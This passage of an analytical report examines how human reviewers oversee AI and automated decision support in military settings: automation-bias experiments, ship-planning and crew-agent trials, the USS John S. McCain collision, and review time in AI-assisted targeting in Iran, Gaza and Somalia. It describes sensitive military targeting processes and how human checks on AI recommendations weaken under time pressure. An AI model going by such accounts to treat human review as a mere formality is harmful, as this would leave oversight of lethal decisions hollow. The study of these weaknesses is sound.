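Before seeing the AI's recommendation, people without the background information gave the same answer as the AI about 60 to 85 per cent of the time, and people with the information did so 80 to 95 per cent of the time. After seeing the recommendation, all the groups agreed with the AI in about 90 per cent of cases. Their final decisions therefore looked alike, but people with the information had mostly reached the answer themselves, while those without it were much more likely to have switched to the AI's answer.

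Srivastava and colleagues conclude that better awareness reduces over-reliance. Their experiment cannot show that it helps people catch errors, because the AI was always right and switching to its answer was therefore always correct. A follow-up that included wrong advice would test whether the better-informed groups keep their own correct answers. They probably would, since they would have reasons for those answers, but people who have just seen an AI be right many times in a row may defer to it even when it is wrong.

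Explanations and background information will not help with a problem that the system leaves out. Suppose a language model summarises an intelligence file and does not mention that it failed to open one of the documents. Every sentence of the summary may be accurate and the explanation may be clear, so the reader would have to think of asking what is missing. This is again an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure.

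### From volunteers to commanders

The cadets and students knew that nobody would die if they got an answer wrong. Most were also young and inexperienced. A commander with twenty years' service may spot a bad plan at once, or may be too sure of an old habit to accept a good one. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with sergeants, mid-career and late-career officers, and members of other services.

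Some features of the experiments probably made errors easier to resist than they would be in a headquarters. The cadets and the people landing the Mars probe committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The warehouse analyst saw the software's label first, and might have described the picture differently without it. Half of the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong. Errors in a working system should be much rarer, so people may stop expecting them. The cadets also worked alone, with no superior waiting for an answer and no colleague who had already confirmed the target.

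Other features of the experiment may have made people perform worse than they would at work. The volunteers had only seven seconds, although reviewers in Gaza reportedly had little more for some targets. They could not ask a colleague, request another picture or postpone the decision. They had no experience of the system and could not learn from its past mistakes. An organisation can also make its staff act more or less cautiously than they would on their own. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the senior officers who wrote the procedures, even if no individual has automation bias.

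The critics' factual claim is therefore plausible but unproven for commanders. Some people follow wrong advice they could have recognised as wrong, and the control-room study is weak evidence that advice can lower awareness. But how often people follow wrong advice depends on who they are, what they can see and how the advice reaches them. The cadets followed it less than half as often as the civilians, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any human reviewer will come to approve whatever the system advises. This result gives little support to defenders of the old rule either, because a commander answers for the staff and software of a particular headquarters, and nobody can infer from a survey of cadets how often that headquarters would catch wrong advice.

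An armed force could measure that rate itself during exercises by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong into the system's real output and counting how many the staff stop. The test would need to include both obvious mistakes and omissions, such as an outdated record shown without its date. If the staff stopped only 4 out of 20, the commander would know before the first real strike that staff approval was a very weak safeguard against the system's errors.

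## How sealift planning and ships divide awareness between people and systems

Most of these experiments tested volunteers working alone, but a large ship needs a crew. A lookout watches the horizon and an engineer watches the engines, while the captain is responsible for both and may see neither. Crews divided awareness this way long before computers, and software now does some of the monitoring. Sealift, the transport of military equipment and supplies by sea, divides awareness further because people ashore decide what a ship carries and where it goes. Ships are therefore a good place to study whether armed forces can deliberately divide awareness without leaving the person responsible uninformed.

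### Who answers for military cargo at sea

In the United States, Military Sealift Command operates more than 140 ships for the armed forces. According to its 2026 handbook, it reports to U.S. Transportation Command, which coordinates military transport by land, sea and air. Most of its people at sea are civilians, usually including the ship's master, or captain, who holds a Coast Guard licence. Naval reserve officers sail on some ships to advise the master about threats. In a war, the government would first activate cargo ships it keeps in reserve, then call on commercial ships whose owners have promised them in exchange for preference in military contracts.

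Each of these people needs only some of the information. Suppose a bearing in a ship's engine is wearing out. The transport planner ashore doesn't need to know about the bearing, only that the ship is now limited to 14 knots and will arrive two days late. The master doesn't need to know why an army brigade wants its bridging equipment by Friday, but does need to know that meeting that deadline matters more than saving fuel. The division works as long as each side passes on the consequences of what it knows. The planner is responsible for the schedule and the master for the safety of the ship, much as a naval captain would be.

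### Choosing among plans ashore

Phorcys, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to use commercial ships for military missions. A drone might take off from one cargo ship, survey an area and land in a specially equipped container on another. Planning this by hand would mean searching shipping schedules for two ships that will be in the right places at the right times. The companies STR and Aptima built a planner called LADON to do this search, and tested how people use it. *Evaluation of a Human-Machine Teaming Approach for Probabilistic Maritime Mission Planning* (Fouse, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) describes the work.

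The user first enters the mission's requirements and limits. LADON then runs an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly generates candidate plans, scores them, keeps the better ones and changes or combines those to make new candidates. It then offers a set of plans, none of which beats another on every measure. For example, plan A might need a flight of 200 kilometres and a wait of three days for the second ship, while plan B needs 350 kilometres and one day. A plan C with 400 kilometres and two days is excluded because B is better on both measures. The software can't choose between A and B without a setting for whether distance or delay matters more, so the user picks one, or changes the requirements and searches again.

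This division of work is sensible because the software handles thousands of schedules that nobody could remember, and the user knows what the mission is for. The user also gets a real choice, unlike the commander in the warehouse case, who got one recommendation and a score. However, the software compares plans only on the measures its designers gave it. If plan C used a port that the user knew to be much safer, but safety was not one of the measures, the user would never have seen the best plan.

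Fouse and colleagues had 22 people try two ways of displaying the plans. The list view showed more detail about each plan, including a map and the ships involved, while the model view lined up the figures for many plans in a table. Half the participants started with each view, and they all rated statements about both views from 1 to 10. They found the task easier with the list view (8.32 against 7.45). They were more confident that they had assessed the plans accurately with the model view (8.09 against 6.82), but this difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.076).

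Even the result on ease is weak. Participants rated thirteen statements. If the researchers tested each one separately, they would have about an even chance of finding at least one "significant" difference when the two views were equally good. Participants also tended to prefer whichever view they used second, so some of the ratings may reflect practice.

More importantly, the study collected ratings of ease and confidence but did not test what participants knew about the plans. Participants said they wanted more context for the figures and more guidance on how the figures should influence their decision, which suggests that some were choosing between figures whose importance they could not judge.

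Macesker, Pattipati and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Validation of a Multi-objective Planning Decision Support System for Ship Routing*, studied a similar choice under time pressure in two experiments where people chose between computer-generated ship routes. Combining tables and graphics reduced their mental effort when they had enough time to decide. People also gave a lot of weight to features of the situation that the algorithm considered only indirectly, through the costs it assigned to routes. How they traded one goal against another depended on the scenario, so priorities that a planner states once, at the start, may not fit the next voyage.

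When a ship is loaded for a landing under fire, the vehicles must be arranged to come off in the order the troops will need them. *Automating Combat Loading to Strengthen LSCO Readiness* (Kirschenman, Constantino et al., 2026) explains that ICODES, the Pentagon's standard loading software, checks balance, stability and the rules for keeping certain cargo apart, but not this tactical order. The software often places urgently needed vehicles behind less urgent ones, so planners have to account for the tactical order themselves and spend a long time rearranging the layout by hand.

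Their new algorithm starts from the priorities of the planner, who puts equipment into groups, such as a platoon or all the engineers, ranks the groups, and can also rank single vehicles within a group. It then produces a layout, usually within a few minutes, that puts the most urgent equipment nearest the ramp and keeps the ship balanced. Ready-made optimisation methods produced usable layouts about 60 per cent of the time. The new algorithm did so in "the overwhelming majority" of tests, though Kirschenman and colleagues give no exact figure.

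They expect planners to spend the time saved on weighing risks and talking to the units on board. That would be a good use of the time, but a planner who receives a finished layout may miss a mistake they would have noticed while working it out by hand, as with the finished plans in the Air Force trials. If a tired officer ranks the engineers third when they should be first, the layout will satisfy every rule in the software, and the troops may discover on the beach that the mine-clearing vehicles are behind forty lorries. The unit's officers could catch this before the ship sails if somebody shows them the layout and tells them the unloading order it is based on.

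### Handing over control of a ship

Planning software leaves the crew to sail the ship, but USNS *Apalachicola*, a 338-foot aluminium catamaran that carries troops and equipment at up to 35 knots, can also sail itself. The shipbuilder Austal USA worked with L3Harris and General Dynamics to fit it with equipment to perceive its surroundings and controls that could steer it from point to point. During trials in July 2022, the Navy also tested switching the ship between manned and unmanned modes, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *U.S. Navy Conducts Unmanned Logistics Prototype Trials Aboard USNS Apalachicola* (2022). The Navy planned later tests at night, in different weather and in encounters with other ships.

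On a passage from Mobile, Alabama, to Miami, the autonomous system on USNS Apalachicola steered among ships, sailing boats and other craft in busy coastal waters. NAVSEA reported in *The future USNS Apalachicola Achieves Milestones with Acceptance Trials* (2022) that the ship spent about 85 per cent of the several days at sea in autonomous mode. If the period lasted three days, people were in control for about 11 hours, which could have been one long stretch in harbour or sixty short interventions in traffic. The difference matters for awareness because a person who takes over in traffic has to know at once where the nearest ships are, what the system was about to do and whether it has released the controls. The published percentage does not show how well anybody knew these things.

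*Apalachicola* has since joined the fleet. As of March 2026, Military Sealift Command's handbook lists it with ten other ships of its type, all crewed by civil service mariners. The handbook does not distinguish it from the others, so the trials have not visibly changed who is on board.

### Officers and software agents in one crew

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) went further in a project called Intelligent Ship, which put several officers and many programs into one simulated crew. Cooke and Tate (2023), in *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*, summarise the results. Experienced officers played the commanding officer, two warfare officers, the officer of the watch and the marine engineering officer on a ship sent to gather information ahead of a task group that had to break a blockade. Each used between one and three programs, or "agents". They included:

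- TACNAV, which proposed routes that complied with the international rules for avoiding collisions
- ACE, which managed power and propulsion, for instance to keep the ship quiet or save fuel
- SYCOIEA, which assessed whether contacts were threats and recommended responses that an operator could accept or veto
- IBIS, which recommended what to repair first after damage and estimated how long it would take
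- CIAO, which settled conflicts between the recommendations of other agents

In the last of four evaluations, the officers worked through parts of the mission twice. In some runs each program advised its own operator separately, and in others the programs also shared information with each other. Connecting the programs seemed to make the officers feel less rushed. During the planning and the passage into disputed waters, it also seemed to lower their situational awareness, and they became less inclined to trust the system.

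Cooke and Tate call these results only "indicative". There were few officers, and they had little training on the programs. They also did the connected runs first, so they may have scored better in the later runs because they had learned the scenario. Another possible explanation is that officers who let software make a plan no longer learn what goes into it.

The officers also generally talked less when the programs were connected, which may be part of the reason. In the first two evaluations, they had used conversation to check that the system was doing what they had asked, because many automatic processes gave no confirmation. The developers built a dashboard to provide confirmation, but the laboratory's servers could not run it alongside everything else during the final evaluation. Conversation also informs people it isn't addressed to. When the engineer tells the captain that a pump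 has failed, the warfare officer hears it too, but he would not overhear the same report if it were sent from one program to another.

*Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, which Tate and Cooke wrote at the end of the project, adds that officers sometimes did not know whether an agent had failed to find a solution or was still calculating, and that this affected both trust and awareness. Tate and Cooke compare the problem with driver assistance in cars, where drivers need to be certain what they are responsible for at any moment. They suggest a further program that would manage the team, share out tasks and monitor how well the people maintain their awareness. They also think officers may need to take manual control in peacetime to stay in practice.

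Settling conflicts between programs can also hide useful information. Suppose SYCOIEA recommends a turn to the left to bring a weapon to bear, and TACNAV recommends a turn to the right to avoid a merchant ship. In a human crew, the two officers would disagree aloud, and the captain would realise that the ship was in a difficult position. If CIAO resolves the conflict and displays one recommended course, the captain may get a better course but miss that warning. Tate and Cooke want such decisions to be explainable, but the captain would have to know about the conflict before asking for an explanation. It would be safer for the display to show every serious conflict, including those the software has settled.

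*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026), a study with Belgian defence funding, surveyed 66 people about what they expect of AI decision support. About half were captains or officers of the watch. Each participant imagined being a master who arrives on the bridge after the officer of the watch has called too late, with another ship already close. Participants first assessed the situation from a chart and a display of nearby ships, and then saw the advice of an AI "maritime assistant".

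The participants neither distrusted the assistant nor strongly trusted it, and neither age nor experience made a clear difference. Most said that its advice had not changed what they intended to do. We can't infer much from this about whether they would resist bad advice, since the assistant was always right and most of them had already judged the situation correctly. Their written comments are more useful. Some expected the assistant to help young officers build up a picture of the traffic, while others feared that the officer "would stop thinking by himself". They also noted that faulty sensors or false GPS signals would lead to wrong advice, and doubted that the assistant could handle several encounters in a row. They were judging from still pictures, but they know the job, and many of them worry about the same loss of skill as critics of targeting software do.

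### The collision of the USS *John S. McCain*

An accident involving the American destroyer *John S. McCain* shows what can happen when a crew divides control of a ship and nobody knows how it is divided. The ship had ordinary control software with touch screens, not AI. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, it entered the Singapore Strait, one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world. Its captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had been on the bridge since 1.15 a.m. The account that follows is mostly from the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, which also cover a separate accident two months earlier.

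At 5.19 Sanchez noticed that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while adjusting the speed. He ordered the helmsman to keep the steering and a sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the throttles for the two propellers. Somebody transferred the steering along with the throttles, but it is unclear who. Soule, whose account draws on the official accident investigation, notes that the lee helmsman and the petty officer supervising the two sailors each reported that they were transferring only the throttles.

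The transfer moved the rudder to the centre. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to keep the ship on course, so the ship began to turn left. The helmsman found that the controls had no effect and reported a loss of steering. Steering no longer worked from the helm station, but anyone at the lee helm could still have steered the ship.

Sanchez ordered the crew to slow down. The transfer had also uncoupled the throttles, as the Naval Safety Command explains in *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, and the lee helmsman reduced only the left one. The right propeller stayed at the 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship further left. Sailors at a backup station in the stern then took over the steering without checking the rudder's position on their console. The rudder was at 33 degrees left, so the ship turned even harder.

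The crew could have quickly returned the steering to the helm by pressing a large red button, but they believed that it would send the steering to the stern, and nobody pressed it, according to the trade magazine Professional Mariner. They sorted out the controls too late to avoid a collision. At about 5.24 the tanker *Alnic MC*, about three times as heavy as the destroyer, hit the destroyer's left side. The impact crushed a sleeping compartment from 15 feet wide to 5, and the compartment probably flooded in less than a minute. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

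Less than four minutes had passed since the steering transfer, which investigators later timed from video footage at 39 seconds after 5.20. During those minutes the captain believed the steering had failed, because the helmsman had said so and no senior officer had questioned it. Nobody on the bridge understood why the ship was turning or where it was heading relative to the tanker. They were so occupied with the controls that they did not sound the whistle or radio the tanker.

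There were 14 people on the bridge, including the captain and, from 4.30, his second-in-command. They lacked shared awareness of which station was steering the ship, which all of them needed to know. Not all of them needed to know how the steering software worked.

### What investigators blamed

In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The damage to the destroyer alone cost over $100 million.

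The NTSB found that the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The crew was also steering in "backup manual" mode, as it usually did. The computer-assisted modes had a safeguard against accidental transfers, but in backup manual another station could take the steering without the helmsman's agreement (NTSB press release, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, 2019). The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use backup manual only in emergencies. In August 2019 officials announced that the Navy would return to mechanical controls, which let a crew see at a glance whether two levers are moving together.

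Training was at least as bad. Several of the sailors on watch were on loan from a cruiser with very different steering controls. Sailors could qualify for their posts without showing that they could transfer control between stations, and the most senior officer responsible for the training standards did not understand the procedure. *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) states that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to use the console when the steering failed. Lack of sleep made things worse, as the bridge crew had slept for an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day and the lee helmsman had not slept at all that night.

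Sanchez also made mistakes. Three of his officers had recommended bringing in a larger and more specialised team before the ship entered the strait, but he decided to wait until 6 a.m. so that the crew could rest. He then rearranged the controls in heavy traffic without warning. In its 2017 statement, the Navy mainly blamed "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", putting much more weight on the crew than the NTSB did two years later. The two explanations are compatible, since a badly trained crew can also be overconfident, but they suggest different remedies, because replacing an overconfident captain would not have changed the console or trained the sailors.

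### Who was punished

The Navy's report calls a captain's responsibility "absolute" but also says that "no single person bears full responsibility" for the collision. The punishments reflected both ideas. The Navy first charged Sanchez with negligent homicide, hazarding a vessel and dereliction of duty. In May 2018 he pleaded guilty to dereliction under an agreement that dropped the other two charges. The judge sentenced him to a letter of reprimand and the loss of $2,000 a month for three months, and he agreed to ask to retire (Simkins, 2018). His lawyer asked for a sentence that reflected "the small slice of responsibility he has". Sanchez told the court, "I am ultimately responsible and stand accountable," according to Stars and Stripes.

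The second-in-command, Commander Jessie Sanchez, had already lost his post, and a disciplinary hearing in February 2018 found him guilty of dereliction. *USS John McCain's Former XO Disciplined* (Task & Purpose) reports that he also received a letter of reprimand. Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler pleaded guilty to dereliction at a separate court-martial the day before the captain's, according to the Associated Press (2018).

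Sanchez was partly in a moral crumple zone, taking blame that belonged to a bad console and a negligent organisation, but some of the blame was his own. He was charged with failing to navigate safely, set a proper watch, follow standing orders and take control of the ship when a system failed. The first three were matters he understood and could decide. He knew the strait was busy, and the software did not prevent him from listening to his officers when they told him he needed a bigger team.

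The fourth is harder to defend, because the Navy said the captain had not been properly trained to handle such a failure on the console. The Navy could fairly reply that a captain should notice gaps in his own training, and that he didn't need to know the console to sound the whistle or warn other ships by radio. But the Navy had installed the console and set the standards for learning it. The NTSB thought the Navy bore the largest share of the blame, which led to new training and equipment but no charge against the Navy.

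The case gives some support to each of the three views of responsibility. The captain was held responsible, as captains always have been, mostly for his own decisions. He also bore some blame for a system he had not had the means to understand. Two subordinates were also punished, which shows that several people can answer for the same accident, each for his own duties, without relieving the captain of responsibility.

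### A late ship, a collision and an unlawful strike

How much a responsible person needs to know depends on what happens when the picture divided between people and systems is wrong. A bad transport plan usually becomes obvious because the ship is late or the cargo does not fit, and a master, a port official or the unit waiting for its equipment may have days to notice and object. The usual result is delay and extra expense. In a war, late ammunition can cause deaths, and a badly loaded landing ship can cause them within minutes, but even then somebody has normally had the chance to inspect the deck before the ship sailed. A planner can therefore leave most of the detail to software, provided that other people look at the plan before it becomes irreversible.

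A bridge crew has only minutes to avoid a collision, but it can look out of the window for information that does not depend on its software. The officers of the *McCain* could have seen the tanker's lights if they had kept looking. Everyone on board is also in danger, and so has a strong reason to speak up. When something goes wrong, nobody can overlook it, and investigators start work the same day. The law mostly treats the result as negligence. The captain of the *McCain* lost $6,000, and his career ended.

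Few of these protections exist in an unlawful strike. The people in danger are outside the headquarters and cannot warn anyone. The commander may see the building only through the system, and a wrong strike can look exactly like a successful one on the screen. If nobody on the ground reports the dead, the headquarters may record that it destroyed a weapons store and use the same settings the next day. The commander may face questions about war crimes as well as competence.

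Dividing awareness between people and systems can therefore work well for planning a voyage but be dangerous for approving an attack, even when the software is equally good. The crew of the *McCain* lacked one fact that they might have learned by checking the right screen or asking one question, and they had less than four minutes to do so. People who review target nominations reportedly often have much less time.

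## Whether human review holds up at the pace of AI-assisted targeting

Armed forces that use AI for targeting say a person makes every decision to attack. Critics say this person often has no time to do more than agree. Governments keep most of the relevant records secret, so the evidence comes largely from anonymous officials, journalists and groups that count civilian deaths.

### From a detection to an approved target

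Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in targeting and logistics, began in April 2017. It developed image recognition software that marks vehicles, people and buildings in pictures from drones and satellites. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines those detections with other intelligence on one screen. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the project, says in Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that all U.S. combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, use the system. By April 2026 it also included Anthropic's language model, Claude.

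In a video that Palantir posted in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the targeting software. As Lyngaas describes the video, the software identifies a possible target and moves it into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Stanley said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

People still do much of the work before and after that step. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a republished Bloomberg investigation, lists the people who have traditionally handled a target: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match targets to weapons), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now sits between the first intelligence reports and the later reviews. Staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and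 assess how each served the operation's aims, but before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes.

Automating this tedious work also removes a point where a person might notice a mistake. Manson adds that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, wanted to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI straight to the people running operations. Bypassing the intelligence staff saves time, but it may also remove review by people who are under less pressure to find something to attack.

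According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery, said a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the 2,000 people who did the targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". If 20 people split the review of those decisions evenly, they would have 72 seconds for each one. They may not need to review the dismissals, since those do not lead to strikes.

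### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That averages about 86 seconds per target. War on the Rocks published this figure in an article arguing that existing review processes were not built for such a pace.

The figure is the average interval between targets. It equals the review time only if one team reviewed every target, one after another, on the day itself. With several teams working at once, the calculation is

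time per target = (number of teams × hours each team works) ÷ number of targets

Twenty teams working around the clock would have 20 × 24 ÷ 1,000 = 0.48 hours, or about 29 minutes, for each of the 1,000 targets. If each team worked only 12 hours, it would have about 14 minutes per target. Twenty is an assumption, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, may have used more or fewer teams.

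Extra teams do not speed up a step that only one person can perform. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each if they worked all 24 hours, or 43 seconds if they worked 12. Commanders can delegate some approvals, but then more junior officers make those decisions.

The calculation also leaves out any work done before the war. Many first-day targets were fixed sites that had been in American databases for years. If 20 teams had spent 12 hours a day reviewing the list for the previous 30 days, they would have had 7.2 hours for each target. A thousand strikes in a day could therefore follow a careful review.

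Earlier work on a target is useful only if the facts have not changed since, so somebody has to look at each site again shortly before the attack. The time available for that last check matters most. Suppose a team needs two hours to get a new picture, compare it with the old one and ask other offices what they know. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 2,000 team-hours, or just over four days for 20 teams working around the clock. A headquarters with a week's notice could manage this, but one that had to finish the list by tomorrow would have to skip most of the checks.

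The pressure may get worse after the first day, when the prepared targets start to run out. Staff cannot have examined targets they find during the operation before it began. Retired General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, said the command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". Hudson reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece, that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

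Manson points out that AI is not necessarily the reason for this pace. A large air force with a long list of targets could probably hit 1,000 in a day without it. But Central Command says AI has helped cut some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds.

Slower operations leave more time to discover a mistake. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the U.S. military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. A boarding party would have discovered what the cargo was before anyone fired a missile at the ship.

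### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried review comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. They described two systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. The Gospel mostly proposed buildings to attack. Lavender marked people as suspected militants because of apparent links to Hamas, and at one stage it had identified 37,000 potential targets. One officer described spending "20 seconds for each target", doing dozens of them a day, and having no value as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, repeats the main claims.

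+972 reported that officers used those seconds mainly to check that the target was a man. This would catch some mistakes, such as when a woman was using a phone that the system had linked to a male militant, but it would not reveal that the software had confused two men with the same name.

The officer's figures suggest that the number of targets was not what made the review so short. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, and an officer with two hours a day for this work could have given each target two minutes. Other duties may have filled the day, superiors may have expected an answer at once, or the officer may have seen no point in looking longer because the screen showed nothing else to check. Limiting nominations per reviewer would help an overloaded headquarters but would do little about any of these causes.

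The Israeli military denied the account in April 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Part of this is compatible with what the officers said, because people could spend only 20 seconds on a target even if the rules required an independent examination. The two sides contradict each other on whether the software picked out suspects or only organised information about people analysts had already identified.

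If the officers were telling the truth, their account is good evidence that some reviews were almost worthless. A few anonymous sources cannot establish how common such reviews were or how long they continued. The 37,000 people were potential targets, and the number does not show how many the military attacked or had wrongly identified. Only the military's records could settle these points.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

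If AI makes human review worse, civilian deaths might rise when an armed force starts using it. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi looked for such a rise in Somalia, where the United States has fought the militant group al-Shabaab for years. Airwars published the analysis on 18 November 2026 together with The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). According to Manson's book, Maven's image recognition software arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results. The deaths per strike in this table are calculated from its figures.

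| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to U.S. forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike, which would be the better sign of careless review.

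Even that sign is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the strikes were independent and the real risk to civilians had not changed, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance roughly one time in four.

The rules for strikes also changed around the same time. The Intercept reports that shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. SpaceWar quotes Amnesty International's finding that strikes surged in April 2017, about eight months before Maven came into use, and that there were 34 between the declaration and the end of that year. The period before Maven therefore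 includes many strikes under the looser rules.

A drone pilot who also worked as a strike analyst in Somalia in 2018 said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes", according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. The pilot described careless people and did not blame software. Human review was apparently failing regardless of Maven, though Maven may have made things worse by giving these people more targets to approve.

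The death counts are in dispute. Airwars gives a minimum count based on reported deaths. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 the U.S. military's Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade. An undercount would matter less for the comparison if it was equally large in both periods, but nobody knows whether it was.

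The analysis cannot show that AI caused the rise in civilian deaths, and The Intercept does not say that it did. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. It also found no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This counts against the claim that AI has already made war safer for civilians, although deaths might have risen further without it. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that did not.

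The early software was inaccurate enough to need careful checking. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* quotes The Intercept's report that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent. Manson's figure is for new terrain with uncertain conditions. The models may have performed better in Somalia, since engineers first trained them on drone video from there.

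A correct detection can also lead to a bad strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm worker, lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said they had been on their way home from an olive press. The U.S. military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding what it meant. Maven supplied the first level of situational awareness, but people had to supply the second while the raid was under way.

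The US military cannot always say whether it used AI in a strike. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that machine learning had helped identify targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of AI in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

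Filler's argument that software makes it easier to hold commanders accountable depends on traceability, meaning records that connect each strike with the system's output. Whitworth's agency puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products, but if the label does not stay with the target through to the strike, an investigator cannot find out what the reviewer saw.

### The school in Minab

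On the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps stood less than 100 yards away, and the school's land had once been part of it. The number of deaths is still uncertain:

- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.
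- Amnesty International put the toll at 156, including 120 children, as Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports. *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian news report, attributes the same numbers to the local prosecutor.
- Bloomberg's investigation gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- In March, UN and Iranian officials gave a total of at least 168, with more than 100 of the dead under 12, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

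The number 168 is the total in one of these counts and the number of children in another, so some reports may have confused the two. In every count, more than 100 children died.

The school building had not been part of the base for about a decade. Amnesty's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The Slovenian report *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* points out that the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. The main American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

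One American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database. As in the hypothetical warehouse case, the organisation had the right information, but it did not reach the people who needed it. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the playground. Perhaps the officials' pictures were older than reported, or nobody recognised what was in them.

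According to Straight Arrow News's summary of a July 2026 CNN report, alerts in the targeting system marked some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review, but three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply target lists at the start of the war. The sources said this directly contributed to the strike on the school. Much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old. Aydogan adds that analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first. This was reasonable, since a missile launcher can move overnight, but it left fixed sites like the one in Minab largely unchecked.

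Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* quotes one of CNN's sources calling the record "obviously old info". If so, the commanders had a reason to ask how old the record was, which the warehouse commander did not. They may still have been unable to tell which records mattered most. If 700 of 1,000 records carry the same warning, it does not help an officer choose the 50 that staff have time to check. But the officer does know that the list is unreliable, and can ask for more time or leave out the sites nearest to civilians.

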